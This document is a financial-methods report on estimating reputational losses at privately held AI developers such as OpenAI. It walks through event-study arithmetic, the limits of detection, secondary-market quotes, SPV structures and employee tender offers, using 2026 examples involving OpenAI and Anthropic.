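# Measuring reputational loss at AI companies whose shares are not publicly traded

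## What reputational loss is and what is missing without a share price

Reputational loss is the fall in a company's value after bad news, minus fines, legal costs and other direct costs. It reflects the expectation that customers will leave or want discounts, lenders will charge more interest, or suppliers will stop giving credit. Economists have estimated such losses since the 1980s, after events such as product recalls, pollution cases and accounting frauds. They could do so because the companies' shares were publicly traded, which gave a price for the whole business the day before the news and the day after.

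AI developers make many safety promises that no law obliges them to keep. When a developer breaks one and no regulator fines it, damage to its reputation may be the only financial penalty, so it would be useful to know whether that penalty is significant. The usual method of measuring it requires a public share price, which OpenAI and many smaller developers do not have. An observer has to use a proxy instead. Candidates include brokers' quotes for privately traded shares, the prices at which employees sell in organised sales, the values that mutual funds put on their holdings, and the terms of funding rounds. Other candidates are futures contracts on the expected share price of a company that has not yet listed, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens.

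### From a fall in the share price to a reputational loss

Economists call the standard method an event study. The analyst finds the date on which the news reached investors and works out the abnormal return, which is the share's price change minus the change expected from the movement of the market or sector:

abnormal return = change in the share price − expected change

In the simplest version, the expected change is the movement of a broad market index. If the market and the share both drop 2%, the abnormal return is zero and the news has no visible effect. A finer version multiplies the index's movement by the share's usual sensitivity to it, so a share that normally moves 1.5% for every 1% in the market would be expected to fall 3% that day. The analyst multiplies the abnormal return by the company's market value on the day before to get a sum of money, then subtracts the direct costs.

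An imaginary developer is worth $100 billion. News breaks that it concealed a safety failure, and its shares fall 9% on a day when the index falls 2%. The abnormal return is −7%, a loss of $7 billion. Investors expect a fine of $0.5 billion, lawsuits costing $1 billion, and repairs and refunds costing another $0.5 billion. Subtracting these costs leaves a reputational loss of $5 billion, or 5% of the company's value.

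The best-known application is to accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began between 1978 and 2002 against firms for misrepresenting their finances. For each case, they added up the abnormal returns, measured against an index of all US-listed shares, on every date when news of it came out. The 384 firms with full data lost an average of 38% of their value and a combined $152.5 billion. Fines accounted for $5.0 billion of this, class-action settlements for $8.6 billion, and what they call the readjustment effect for $37.4 billion. They estimated that the remaining $101.5 billion, or 66.6% of the total, was lost reputation.

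The readjustment effect is the value a firm loses when investors correct for inflated figures. In one illustration, a firm has assets of $100 and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets. Managers inflate the books by $10, which raises the firm's value from $150 to $165. When the truth comes out, the extra $15 disappears even if nobody trusts the firm any less. An AI developer that had exaggerated its revenue or what its model can do would lose value in the same way, and an analyst who did not subtract this correction would count it as damage to reputation.

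Reputational loss is a remainder, so it includes whatever the analyst hasn't subtracted. Karpoff and colleagues deliberately left in the time managers spend on an investigation and the cost of new internal controls. Any error in the estimated abnormal fall also changes the result. If the true abnormal fall at the imaginary developer was 3% rather than 7%, the reputational loss was $1 billion rather than $5 billion, however carefully the analyst estimated the fine.

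We can't assume that the two-thirds share holds for AI companies, because accounting fraud injures the investors who set the share price, while a safety failure may injure people who never dealt with the company. If customers and lenders carry on as before, the company suffers no reputational loss in this sense, however great the harm. But Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings that the parties could not easily enforce. A developer that asks customers to trust safety work they cannot inspect seems to be such a firm, so its reputational losses may therefore be larger.

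Even this study was missing share prices on some of the later dates, because 190 of the 384 firms failed or left the exchange before their cases ended. The three economists think their total is too low as a result. A private company normally has no share price at all.

### Which AI developers have a share price

Two large AI developers gained a public share price in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been public for years.

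A listed company's share price may barely reflect damage to its AI business if the company also has other large businesses. If AI made up a fifth of a group's value and a scandal destroyed a tenth of that fifth, the group's share price would fall 2%, which is a normal daily move. Tangermann (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that SpaceX is difficult to compare directly with Anthropic because it was already running a successful rocket business. Alphabet has the same problem on a larger scale because of its advertising business. Constantin called Anthropic the first big "pure-play" AI stock, one whose price depends on AI and little else. That makes it the natural benchmark for OpenAI, although in early December 2026 it had only about two weeks of price history.

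OpenAI is still private. Fortune's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the magazine in September that the company would not rush to go public. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports from the same interview that he ruled out listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and giving safety and alignment work as the reason. By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027, and the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI will therefore have no public share price to reflect safety news until 2027 at the earliest.

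Private companies issue common shares, which employees usually hold, and preferred shares, which usually go to investors and carry extra rights, such as a right to be paid first if the company is sold. Because of these extra rights, the price of one kind can't be taken as the price of the other.

### Noise, lag and manipulability

A proxy can go wrong in ways that a stock exchange mostly prevents. It helps to put the same questions to each one.

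Noise is movement in the measured value that is unrelated to the news, and listed shares have plenty of it. On 24 November Anthropic's share fell about 12% by midday and nobody could immediately say why, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Had a safety scandal broken that morning, most readers would have attributed the whole fall to it. A proxy has the same underlying movement, since the company's value changes daily even when nobody quotes it. It also has its own error, because two brokers may quote different prices on the same afternoon and a fund's valuation committee has to use judgement.

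Lag is the time between the news and the first measurement that could reflect it. For a listed share, this is minutes during trading hours. For a private company, it may be weeks or months, and the date on a number can be misleading. If buyers and sellers agree on a price in March but sign the deal in May, the price reflects nothing that happened in April. A measurement from before the news is just as important. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's first trade, a group of scientists signed a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", as Constantin noted. There was no public price from before the statement, so an event study had no starting point, even though the listing was only a day away.

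Manipulability is how easily someone with a stake in the number can move it. Moving the price of a heavily traded share takes a great deal of money and may be a crime, but in a thin market a single order can do it. The company may also decide when shares are sold and who may take part, so it can wait for a bad month to pass. That distortion is harder to spot than a false price because no price is recorded for that month.

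Distinguishing manipulation from noise and lag matters in practice because statistical methods can correct for noise and lag but not for manipulation. Random errors point in both directions, so they shrink when averaged over many events. If someone props up a price after every piece of bad news, the errors all point the same way, and averaging doesn't reduce them.

### The smallest detectable fall

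How bad would a scandal have to be before it showed? Suppose an observer takes one reading before the news and one after. The measured change contains the effect of the news, the errors in both readings, and everything else that moved the company's value in between. If those disturbances are independent of each other, their variances add:

variance of the measured change = 2 × (reading error)² + (daily volatility)² × (trading days between readings)

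Reading error is the typical distance, as a standard deviation, between the proxy and the price an open market would have set that day. It enters the sum twice, once for each reading. Only error that changes between readings matters, because a quote that is always 20% too high still gives the right percentage change. Daily volatility is the standard deviation of the company's daily price change. It enters once for each day of waiting, since price changes on different days are close to independent. The square root of the sum is the standard deviation of the measured change.

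The next step is to decide how sure the observer wants to be. A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting moves in both directions, and so requires a measured change at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. But if the true fall is exactly 1.96 standard deviations, bad luck will bring the measured one in below the line half the time. To catch the fall in 80% of cases, it has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. The two numbers add up to 2.8:

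smallest detectable fall = 2.8 × standard deviation of the measured change

This is the smallest drop in value that an observer would usually be able to tell apart from the proxy's ordinary movement.

A listed share with a daily volatility of 4% moves by less than 4% on about two days in three, and its reading error is close to zero. Over three trading days the standard deviation is 4% × √3, or 6.9%, and the smallest detectable fall is about 19%. The imaginary developer's 7% is well below that. Anthropic's shares had one fall of 8.5% and another of about 12% within their first three full trading days, so 4% is not a pessimistic assumption for a newly listed AI company. If daily volatility were 6%, the smallest detectable fall over three days would be 29%.

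Now take a proxy for a private company with the same daily volatility, a reading error of 5%, and readings 30 trading days apart, or about six weeks. The variance, in squared percentage points, is 2 × 25 for the errors plus 16 × 30 for the wait, which comes to 530. The standard deviation is 23%, and the smallest detectable fall is about 64%. (At that size percentages no longer add up neatly. A calculation in logarithms puts the threshold nearer 48%, which is still a catastrophe.)

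The wait accounts for 480 of the 530. A perfect reading every six weeks would lower the threshold only to 61%, while the same imprecise reading every three days would lower it to 28%, so shortening the wait helps far more than improving the precision.

Karpoff and colleagues counted abnormal returns only on announcement dates, partly to exclude unrelated price movements. Their average case lasted more than 50 months. With a daily volatility of 4%, the standard deviation of returns over 50 months would be above 100%, so no fall in the share price could stand out.

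The observer can also reduce the daily volatility used in the formula by subtracting the movement of listed rivals, since much of what moves one AI company's share price moves the others' too. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fall on 20 November came during a broad retreat from AI stocks. Attributing that fall to the scientists' statement of two days earlier would have counted a sector-wide decline as Anthropic's own reputational loss.

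| Daily volatility left after subtracting rivals | Listed share, readings 3 days apart | Proxy with 5% reading error, readings 30 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (nothing subtracted) | 19% | 64% |
| 3% | 15% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 37% |
| 0% (perfect subtraction) | 0% | 20% |

Rivals must explain 44% of the variance to reduce the ordinary movement from 4% to 3%, and 75% to reduce it to 2%, which would be a very close match. The bottom row assumes that all the ordinary movement is gone, which cannot be achieved in practice. Even then, two readings that are each off by 5% would make any fall smaller than about 20% undetectable, so the proxy at its theoretical best is no better than the raw share price over three days.

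Subtracting a rival's price change can also make the estimate worse, because it brings in the rival's own troubles. If the two companies are equally volatile, subtraction lowers the variance only when the correlation between their price changes is above 0.5. Using a basket of several rivals is safer, and so is scaling the basket by the company's usual sensitivity to it. But estimating that sensitivity takes a long run of past prices, which a private company lacks, so the observer has to guess it.

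Subtracting rivals' share price changes can also bias the estimate in either direction. If one developer's accident makes investors expect strict regulation of all developers, rivals' shares fall too, and the subtraction removes part of the effect. If customers switch to a competitor, the competitor's shares rise and the subtraction overstates the damage. An observer can say in advance which is more likely for a given piece of news, and probably should, because either explanation will fit after the fact.

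### How large a fall to expect

These detection limits matter less when a scandal causes a very large loss, as some do. The firms that Karpoff and colleagues studied had an average abnormal return of −25% on the day of the first public sign of trouble, with a median of about −18%. The one-day detection threshold for a listed share with 4% volatility is about 11%, so the typical accounting scandal would be clearly visible in the share price, but not on the six-week proxy. The sample includes only cases that ended in enforcement, so it leaves out scares that came to nothing.

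For an AI developer that has broken a safety promise, a data breach may be a closer comparison than false accounts. The breached company reported its finances accurately but failed to protect something it said it would protect. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) treats breaches as a clear test case for how firms respond when their reputation is destroyed. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to report material cyber incidents in a dedicated filing, which gives researchers a date for each disclosure.

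Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, gathered 54 of these filings by 36 companies and measured the change in share price from the close on the day before each filing to the close five trading days after it. The average change was −3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%.

Block used raw price changes without subtracting market movements, so some of the spread comes from the market, and abnormal returns would probably vary less. The 3.07% fall also includes clean-up costs and expected lawsuits, so the reputational part is presumably smaller. Some investors may have heard about an incident before the company filed, in which case the measured fall misses part of the reaction.

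Company size matters more than any of that. Firms worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. OpenAI, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, is more than 600 times the size of the largest firm in the small group. The best guess from this evidence is that a cyber incident at a company that large would have an effect of around zero, and 3% is a generous assumption.

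Suppose it is right anyway. With a spread of 9.36%, a single event would have to cause a fall of about 26% before an observer could usually detect it. An average over many events is steadier, because its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of their number, and the number required is

events needed = (2.8 × 9.36 ÷ 3.07)² ≈ 73

Block had 54 events and still obtained a statistically significant result (p = 0.0098). Block tested only for falls, which lowers the multiplier from 2.8 to about 2.5 and the requirement to just under 60 events. Even a two-sided test on 54 events would find a significant result about two times in three if the true average were 3.07%. A single event at one company would rarely be enough, even with a share price.

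There is less evidence on AI risk specifically, and it concerns a slightly different question. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they described. Shen then measured how strongly each US share moved with each type of news and tested whether the more sensitive shares earned different returns. Four types produced a usable daily measure, and of these only misinformation was reliably linked to returns. The peaks in the misinformation measure came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. The category for safety failures of AI systems produced no usable measure.

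Shen's result does not show how far one company's share price would fall after its own safety failure. Shen was looking for a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for a risk they cannot avoid by spreading their money across investments. They can avoid the risk of a scandal at one developer this way, so, as Shen explains, that risk should carry no premium. The developer's shareholders could still lose a great deal of money in such a scandal.

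A 3.07% loss on a valuation of $1.25 trillion is about $38 billion, which is a severe penalty. At that valuation, only losses above roughly $240 billion would usually be detectable over three days in a listed share with 4% daily volatility, and only losses above roughly $800 billion with the six-week proxy. Averaging over repeated events would not make the proxy practical. Its standard deviation is 23%, so detecting a mean fall of 3.07% would take about 440 events. If they all happened at one company and each needed its own six-week interval, collecting them would take more than fifty years.

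## Quotes and trades on the secondary market

Selling private shares takes roughly six weeks, the interval used in those calculations. Employees and early investors sell their existing shares on the secondary market, through brokers and online platforms. Journalists quote prices from this market much as they would a public share price, and they did so repeatedly for OpenAI in 2026. But "OpenAI is trading at $933 billion" could be based on a seller's asking price, a buyer's offer, a completed sale or a computer model's estimate. These figures can be far apart on the same day, and they change at different speeds after bad news.

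### One sale from start to finish

An engineer at an AI developer who wants to sell 10,000 shares could use Forge, a US platform for trading private shares. According to Forge's guide for sellers, she would first prove that she owns the shares and post an asking price, say $50 a share. A buyer might offer $44. Bids on the platform are not binding, so the buyer could still withdraw. If the two then negotiated and agreed on $47, they would sign a selling agreement.

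On a stock exchange, the sale would be nearly complete at this point. Here the platform has to notify the developer, which usually holds a right of first refusal, meaning it may buy the shares itself on the terms the engineer has just agreed. Existing investors sometimes hold the same right. The board typically has 30 to 45 business days to decide whether to buy. Many companies also require the board's consent to any sale, and Forge's *Understanding transfer restrictions in the private market* explains that a board can use this power to block a sale even after both sides have signed. If the developer lets the sale go ahead, the engineer receives the money within about a week. In most direct sales, Forge charges the seller 2% to 4%, and only if the sale completes.

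Forge and the investment bank William Blair both put the time from match to completion at 45 to 60 days or more. Some sales take longer. Zheng and Wilkins (2026) note in *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch*, a report from the data company PitchBook, that refusal periods can last 90 days or more.

If a scandal breaks in the third week after the engineer signs, the sale may still complete in week eight at $47, a price agreed before the news. If the buyer had still been negotiating when the news came out, they might have walked away, leaving no trade to record. The observer needs the date of the agreement, which newspaper figures rarely include.

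The engineer may not be able to sell directly, since some companies let holders of common shares sell only to private funds. Such a fund is usually a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold shares in one company. Investors buy units of the SPV, and only the SPV appears on the developer's list of shareholders. Zheng and Wilkins explain that only this first layer needs the board's approval, so a second SPV can buy units of the first, and a third units of the second, without the developer's involvement. On Caplight, a platform that collects data on private share sales, sales through single-layer SPVs overtook direct sales by value in the first half of 2026.

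The price of an SPV unit is a poor guide to the price of the share inside it. If a buyer pays $100 for a unit in a two-layer structure and each layer charges a 5% upfront fee, only $90.25 goes into shares. Treating the $100 as the share price would overstate it by 11%. Fees differ between SPVs, so unit prices can fall from one trade to the next even when the share price has not. Some sellers don't own the shares they claim to hold, and US authorities charged several fund managers over this in 2025.

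### How much trading there is

Zheng and Wilkins estimate that investors bought between $90.3 billion and $123.9 billion of existing shares in US venture-backed companies in the year to June 2026. Recorded sales account for only $29.7 billion. Tender offers, in which a company lets employees or other holders sell at a fixed price, made up $19.1 billion of that. The other $10.6 billion came from trades on platforms and through brokers, after a deduction for sales that two firms may both have reported.

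The rest comes from a model. Zheng and Wilkins took the 65 most actively traded companies and calculated how much of each belonged to the investors from each funding round. They assumed that 30% of a stake was for sale if it was more than ten years old, 15% if it was between five and ten years old, and 1% if it was newer or came from a late round. This gave $94.2 billion with OpenAI and Anthropic and $60.6 billion without them, and the difference accounts for the whole width of the range. Recorded negotiated trades therefore make up about a tenth of the midpoint estimate and provide much of the market's price information.

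Most of the trading is in a few companies. On Hiive, another platform, the top 20 companies accounted for 86% of trading value in the second quarter of 2026, and the top five for 50.3%. Caplight's top five made up 42% over twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted plenty of attention, but there is very little data on smaller AI developers.

A rough calculation shows how little these trades can reveal about a scandal. Caplight recorded $4.7 billion of trades in the year. Morningstar (2026), a financial research company that uses Caplight's data to produce its own daily price, puts the average trade at $2.5 million, which implies about 1,900 trades. If trades outside the top five companies are of similar size, they number about 1,100. Connect Money reports that Caplight has pricing for 370 companies, so shares in a typical one would trade about three times a year. At a daily volatility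 of 4%, even a perfectly accurate price every four months could reveal a fall only if it were at least about 64%, calculated in logarithms. Trades in smaller companies are probably smaller and so more frequent, but a developer would still have to come close to collapse before a scandal showed in its share price.

Buyers also know less than shareholders in a listed company. Many secondary trades come without information rights, which entitle an investor to see a company's accounts and other internal figures. Without them, a buyer who reads that a developer broke a safety promise can't check whether its customers are leaving, and may ignore a story that is badly hurting the business or panic over a harmless one.

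### Asking prices, bids, completed trades and model prices

Sellers are often slow to lower their asking prices after bad news. During an earlier downturn, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, described sellers who insisted on the price of the last funding round while the average bid was about 39% below it. The gap between bids and asking prices stayed at around 23% for three months, and few trades went through. The downturn would have looked like a crash to someone who followed only the bids, but it barely showed in the asking prices.

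Bids respond faster, but they are cheap to make. Posting a bid or a listing on Hiive is free, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Buyers also have reason to start low. Notice, a company that publishes prices for private shares, warns that people rarely open a negotiation with their final price.

A completed trade is better evidence than a quote because both sides have committed to the price. But Forge cautions that the last matched price can become stale, particularly after a change of leadership or a new funding round. Forge also calculates a 90-day average of completed trades, weighted by volume, which is even slower to reflect a change. If trading is even and the shares fall 10% overnight, a month later only a third of the trades in the average will be from after the fall, so the average will be down by about 3.3%, and it will take the full 90 days to show the whole drop.

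The platforms use models to estimate prices for days without trades. Forge calculates its price daily, and Notice updates its price every three seconds, which is more often than the shares trade. Hiive (2024) cautions that its figures are estimates and may be based on only a few bids, listings and trades.

| Published price | Inputs | Main difficulty after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Forge | Funding rounds, completed trades on Forge and elsewhere, current bids and asking prices | Very few inputs for some companies; includes bids that commit nobody |
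| Caplight, as Morningstar describe it | Funding rounds, trades adjusted for SPV fees, bids and asking prices, similar listed companies | Smoothing spreads a sudden fall over several days |
| Hiive | Activity on Hiive, through an unpublished algorithm | Ignores trade size, share class and whether the buyer got shares or SPV units |
| Notice | Funding rounds, tax appraisals, mutual fund valuations, trades and quotes, similar companies | Leans on similar companies when trading is thin; recalculates past prices |

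The use of similar companies matters most for measuring reputation. When Notice's algorithm finds no recent agreement on a company's price, it relies heavily on a basket of comparable companies. This is a reasonable way to value a portfolio, but a price that only follows the basket will show an abnormal return of about zero after the analyst subtracts the movement of rivals, whatever the developer has done. The analyst could easily mistake that result for evidence that investors didn't care.

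Even when shares are trading, a pricing model may give little weight to the trades that first reflect a reputational loss. If the first buyer to react to a scandal pays 15% less than the previous buyer, the trade looks the same in the data as a typing error or an attempt at manipulation. The pricing service Notice designed its price so that activity outside the consensus has very little effect on it. This makes the price harder to manipulate, but it also delays the effect of real bad news until enough other traders agree.

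Smoothing can even make a fall seem to begin before the news. Morningstar fills gaps in its data by drawing a straight line between the known prices on either side. If a share trades at $100, doesn't trade for 20 days, and then trades at $90 because of a scandal on day 10, the line gives $95.50 on day 9 and $94.50 on day 11. An event study around day 10 would find a fall of about 1% instead of 10%, and a slide that began more than a week before the scandal, as if the story had leaked.

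Morningstar then combines Caplight's prices with those of another data company, Zanbato, and gives more weight to whichever source's prices have been steadier. A source whose prices fall promptly after bad news may look unsteady and so get less weight.

Notice also recalculates its historical prices when it receives new data. Someone who checks in June for the price on the day before a March scandal may get a different number from the one Notice showed in March, and can't recover the original unless they saved it. Notice told users that version 2.0 of its model could likewise shift the price levels of companies with little trading, even if nothing about the companies had changed.

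Notice expects 80% of next trades to be within 9% of its published price when its data agree closely, and within 20% when they don't. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 7% and 16%. With readings three trading days apart and a daily volatility of 4%, the smallest detectable fall would be about 34% in the better case and 65% in the worse one, compared with 19% for a listed share. If the calculation uses logarithms, the 34% and 65% become roughly 29% and 48%. These thresholds may be too high, because some of the error comes from the trades themselves, which are imperfect prices. But the calculation also assumes that Notice's model reflects the news within three days, which is doubtful given how these models work.

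### OpenAI's prices in April, July and September 2026

OpenAI announced a funding round on 31 March that valued it at $852 billion. The next day, Bloomberg reported that some holders could not sell their shares. According to Oninvest's summary of the story, *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, about six institutional investors had asked the broker Next Round Capital to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI stock. The broker's founder said the firm couldn't find one buyer among the hundreds of institutional investors on its books.

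The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Shares Surge in Demand as OpenAI Struggles on Secondary Market* also gives a price, a valuation of $765 billion, which is 10% below the round. It describes this as a discount that still failed to attract buyers, in which case the shares would only have sold for less. If the price was instead a bid, somebody was willing to buy at that valuation.

About three weeks later, Business Insider reported that OpenAI was trading at about $880 billion on secondary platforms such as Forge, according to The Next Web (2026). That is 15% above the earlier $765 billion and 3% above the valuation in the funding round. Readers who saw both numbers in reposts might well have thought that OpenAI had lost and regained around $100 billion in a month.

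The rise might have been real. At a daily volatility of 4%, the standard deviation over 15 trading days is 15.5%, so a rise of that size would be unremarkable even if both readings were perfectly accurate. But the readings came from different sources and measured different things, so their difference doesn't show how much of the rise was real.

A figure from July allows a cleaner comparison. Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* gives a valuation of $933 billion on Caplight, up 20% in three months. That implies a Caplight valuation of about $778 billion in April, when the other platforms valued OpenAI at $880 billion, or 13% more. If both sources were equally inaccurate and their errors were independent, each had an error of around 9%. One pair of numbers is weak evidence for that estimate, though the estimate falls between the two error levels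 implied by Notice's ranges.

The two platforms' figures differ on whether secondary investors had marked OpenAI down in April, as well as on the size of the change. Caplight's figure implies that these investors valued OpenAI at about 9% less than the new funding round did, while the other platform's implies that they valued it at slightly more.

Buyers agreed that demand had recovered by July, and several traders credited OpenAI's new models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and its coding agent, Codex. Dave McClure, whose firm Practical Venture Capital buys private shares, told Business Insider that interest had revived in the previous month. He attributed the weak demand in the spring to stories about slower growth, executives who were ill or leaving, Anthropic's progress and Elon Musk's lawsuit. He did not list safety, though safety news may still have contributed in April.

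In early September, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* that demand for OpenAI had recovered somewhat from its lows earlier in the year. Meanwhile, Anthropic's valuation on Caplight had reached about $1.4 trillion, up more than 400% in a year.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 April | $765 billion, with $600 million of shares unsold | $2 billion of buyers' cash waiting | Next Round Capital, through Bloomberg |
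| 23 April | About $880 billion | About $1 trillion | Platforms such as Forge, through Business Insider |
| July | $933 billion | $1.2 trillion | Caplight for OpenAI and unnamed secondary markets for Anthropic, both through Business Insider |
| Early September | Demand partly recovered; no price given | About $1.4 trillion | Caplight, through Garfinkle |

### Unsold shares and waiting buyers

The $600 million of OpenAI stock that nobody would buy may be more informative than any of these prices. When bad news hits a private company, holders can refuse to sell for less and buyers can refuse to pay the old price. Trading then stops, and the last trade's price is still displayed. Unsold shares show that something has changed before any trade does. Oninvest notes that a year earlier, buyers would have taken similar blocks of OpenAI stock within days.

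Fees can also be a sign of weak demand. In spring 2026, according to Bloomberg's source, banks including Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were offering OpenAI shares to wealthy clients without charging a commission. Goldman was still charging its usual 15% to 20% of any profits on Anthropic shares. Waiving the fee lowers the client's cost without changing the quoted price.

Comparing demand for two companies at the same broker partly controls for changes that affect the whole AI sector. In July, Glen Anderson, chief executive of the broker Rainmaker Securities, said that Anthropic was attracting five buyers for every two who wanted OpenAI. A general retreat from AI would have reduced both numbers but might have left the ratio unchanged.

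Still, a low ratio need not mean that investors think badly of OpenAI. In April, when the latest funding rounds valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion, Adam Crawley, a co-founder of the trading platform Augment, said buyers were betting that Anthropic would catch up. An investor with a fixed sum could admire both companies and buy only the cheaper one.

Counts of waiting buyers are easy to inflate, too. If a fund asks five brokers to find it $50 million of Anthropic stock, the brokers may report $250 million of demand between them. Restricting supply also lengthens the queue. In September Christine Healey, who runs a brokerage for private shares, estimated that demand for Anthropic was three to five times supply. But Anthropic had tightened its control over who could become a shareholder, and another investor told Garfinkle that it was difficult to buy less than $25 million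 of its stock. For OpenAI, $500,000 to $1 million was probably enough. Anthropic's popularity and its restrictions on shareholders both contribute to that difference.

A queue also can't be converted into a loss in dollars. The unsold $600 million was about 0.07% of OpenAI's valuation, and we can't tell from the lack of buyers how far the price would have had to drop. At best, the count indicates the direction of a change and its approximate date. For safety news, the most useful count would be a weekly one from a single broker, made the same way each time and starting well before the event.

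### Why prices tend to be too high

A private share price mostly reflects the views of optimists. Suppose ten investors follow a developer, and holders have three equal blocks of shares to sell. The investors value a block at $130, $120, $110, $100, $95, $90, $85, $80, $75 and $70 million. The three most optimistic investors buy the blocks for up to $110 million each, although the average valuation is $95.5 million. After a scandal, the other seven cut their valuations by a fifth. The average falls by 12.5%, but the price can stay at $110 million because the three buyers haven't changed their valuations.

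In a public market, the seven sceptics could sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Their sales would increase supply and push the price down. Transfer restrictions make this hard with private shares. Caplight has offered products for betting against private companies, as Connect Money reports, but each bet needs someone willing to take the other side.

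Existing holders who lose confidence can still sell, and in a thin market a few sellers can move the price a lot. If one more block came up for sale after the scandal, the highest remaining offer would be $80 million. The price would drop by 27%, more than twice the fall in average opinion. So the same scandal might leave the price unchanged or reduce it severely, depending on how many holders are free to sell that month.

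The bias doesn't keep prices up forever. Zheng and Wilkins chart completed trades on Forge by the year each company last raised money. Companies that last raised money in 2026 traded at a median price equal to that of their last round, while those that last raised money in 2021 traded at a median of 59% below theirs. Markdowns that large show that prices can reflect bad news, but the chart covers years, so it can't show whether any price reacted within days.

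Most of the information in the press comes from people who earn money when shares change hands. At its usual rates, Forge earns $200,000 to $400,000 from the seller alone on a $10 million sale, and nothing if the deal falls through. Brokers also benefit from excitement because it attracts customers. Even Next Round, which was frank about its unsold OpenAI stock, also said that buyers had $2 billion ready for Anthropic, which a broker would want Anthropic's shareholders to hear. Investors have their own interests too. Clara Vydyanath of Underline Capital told Garfinkle that OpenAI was "a phenomenal deal" in September, a view that would suit anyone holding the shares. These statements may be true, but they are weak evidence of a price.

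People can also interfere with the published prices more directly. Since Forge's model includes non-binding bids, a large shareholder could ask a friend to post a few high ones after a scandal. Forge checks the identity of its users, and Notice verifies trades and gives more weight to brokers with a longer trading record. These checks make it harder to invent trades, but they are less useful against a real investor who posts a bid with no intention of going through with it.

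Developers have more power over the record than any trader does. In May 2026 Anthropic listed eight firms that it had not authorised to trade its shares, and warned that any transfer without its board's approval was "void and will not be recognized on our books and records". OpenAI had said in a July 2025 notice that transfers without its written consent would be void. In April 2026 it repeated that unapproved deals could leave buyers with nothing.

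Anthropic's warning alarmed people who held its shares through SPVs, some of whom feared they had lost everything. By mid-July the company had taken seven of the eight firms off the list. Zheng and Wilkins think Anthropic and similar companies are unlikely to cancel existing SPVs' holdings, because the legal work would be arduous. They expect the stricter rules to mostly affect new SPVs. But a buyer who fears cancellation will pay less for an SPV unit even if the company is thriving. An observer who saw those prices fall in May could have mistaken a dispute about paperwork for damage to Anthropic's reputation, especially on Hiive, whose published prices don't distinguish SPV units from shares.

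Refusals can distort prices in the opposite direction. According to Forge, one reason companies use a right of first refusal is that they consider the price too low. In Forge data charted by Zheng and Wilkins, companies used the right at an average rate of 17.7% from 2019 to early 2026. A company that buys the shares itself still completes a sale at the low price, but no trade is completed if the board withholds its consent. A developer that blocked every low-priced sale after a scandal would therefore have a trading record that showed no fall in its share price.

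## Employee tender offers

A developer that can block a private share sale can also organise one through a tender offer. The company chooses the date, the buyers and the sellers, and helps set the price. The tender price may therefore be less reliable than it looks, even though it comes from actual sales and a broker's quote does not.

### How a tender works

Press reports describe OpenAI's tender of autumn 2025 in unusual detail. OpenAI began by finding investors and negotiating a price. By mid-August they were discussing a valuation of $500 billion, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI excluded early investors, who can sell in some tenders. In early September it made the offer to current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years, as Newsio (2025) reports. They had until the end of the month to decide. During this process OpenAI raised the limit on total sales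 from $6 billion to $10.3 billion, according to Channelchek's *OpenAI Expands Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500B Valuation*. By 2 October employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares.

Tender offers usually limit how much each person can sell. Fortune (2024) reported that the limit was $10 million in OpenAI's tender of late 2024. Stock worth $2 billion was eligible for sale, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. When sellers offer more stock than the buyer has agreed to take, the organiser reduces how much they can sell, whereas on a stock exchange the price would fall. At OpenAI, former employees bore the risk of such a reduction, because the company guaranteed them sales of only $2 million each.

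Employees see the terms of the offer, but the public mostly relies on leaked figures, which can be wrong. RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (2025) gives the $500 billion figure that most outlets reported for the October tender, while Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* puts the valuation at about $400 billion. Using the lower figure would understate the valuation by about 20%, apart from any question of whether the price was fair.

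### The tax valuation of common shares

Private US companies also have their common shares appraised for tax purposes. This 409A appraisal, named after a section of the tax code, is separate from the tender price, though both are often based on the same funding round. A company needs the appraisal when it grants stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed at the time of the grant. If that price is below the fair market value of a common share, the employee may owe tax immediately.

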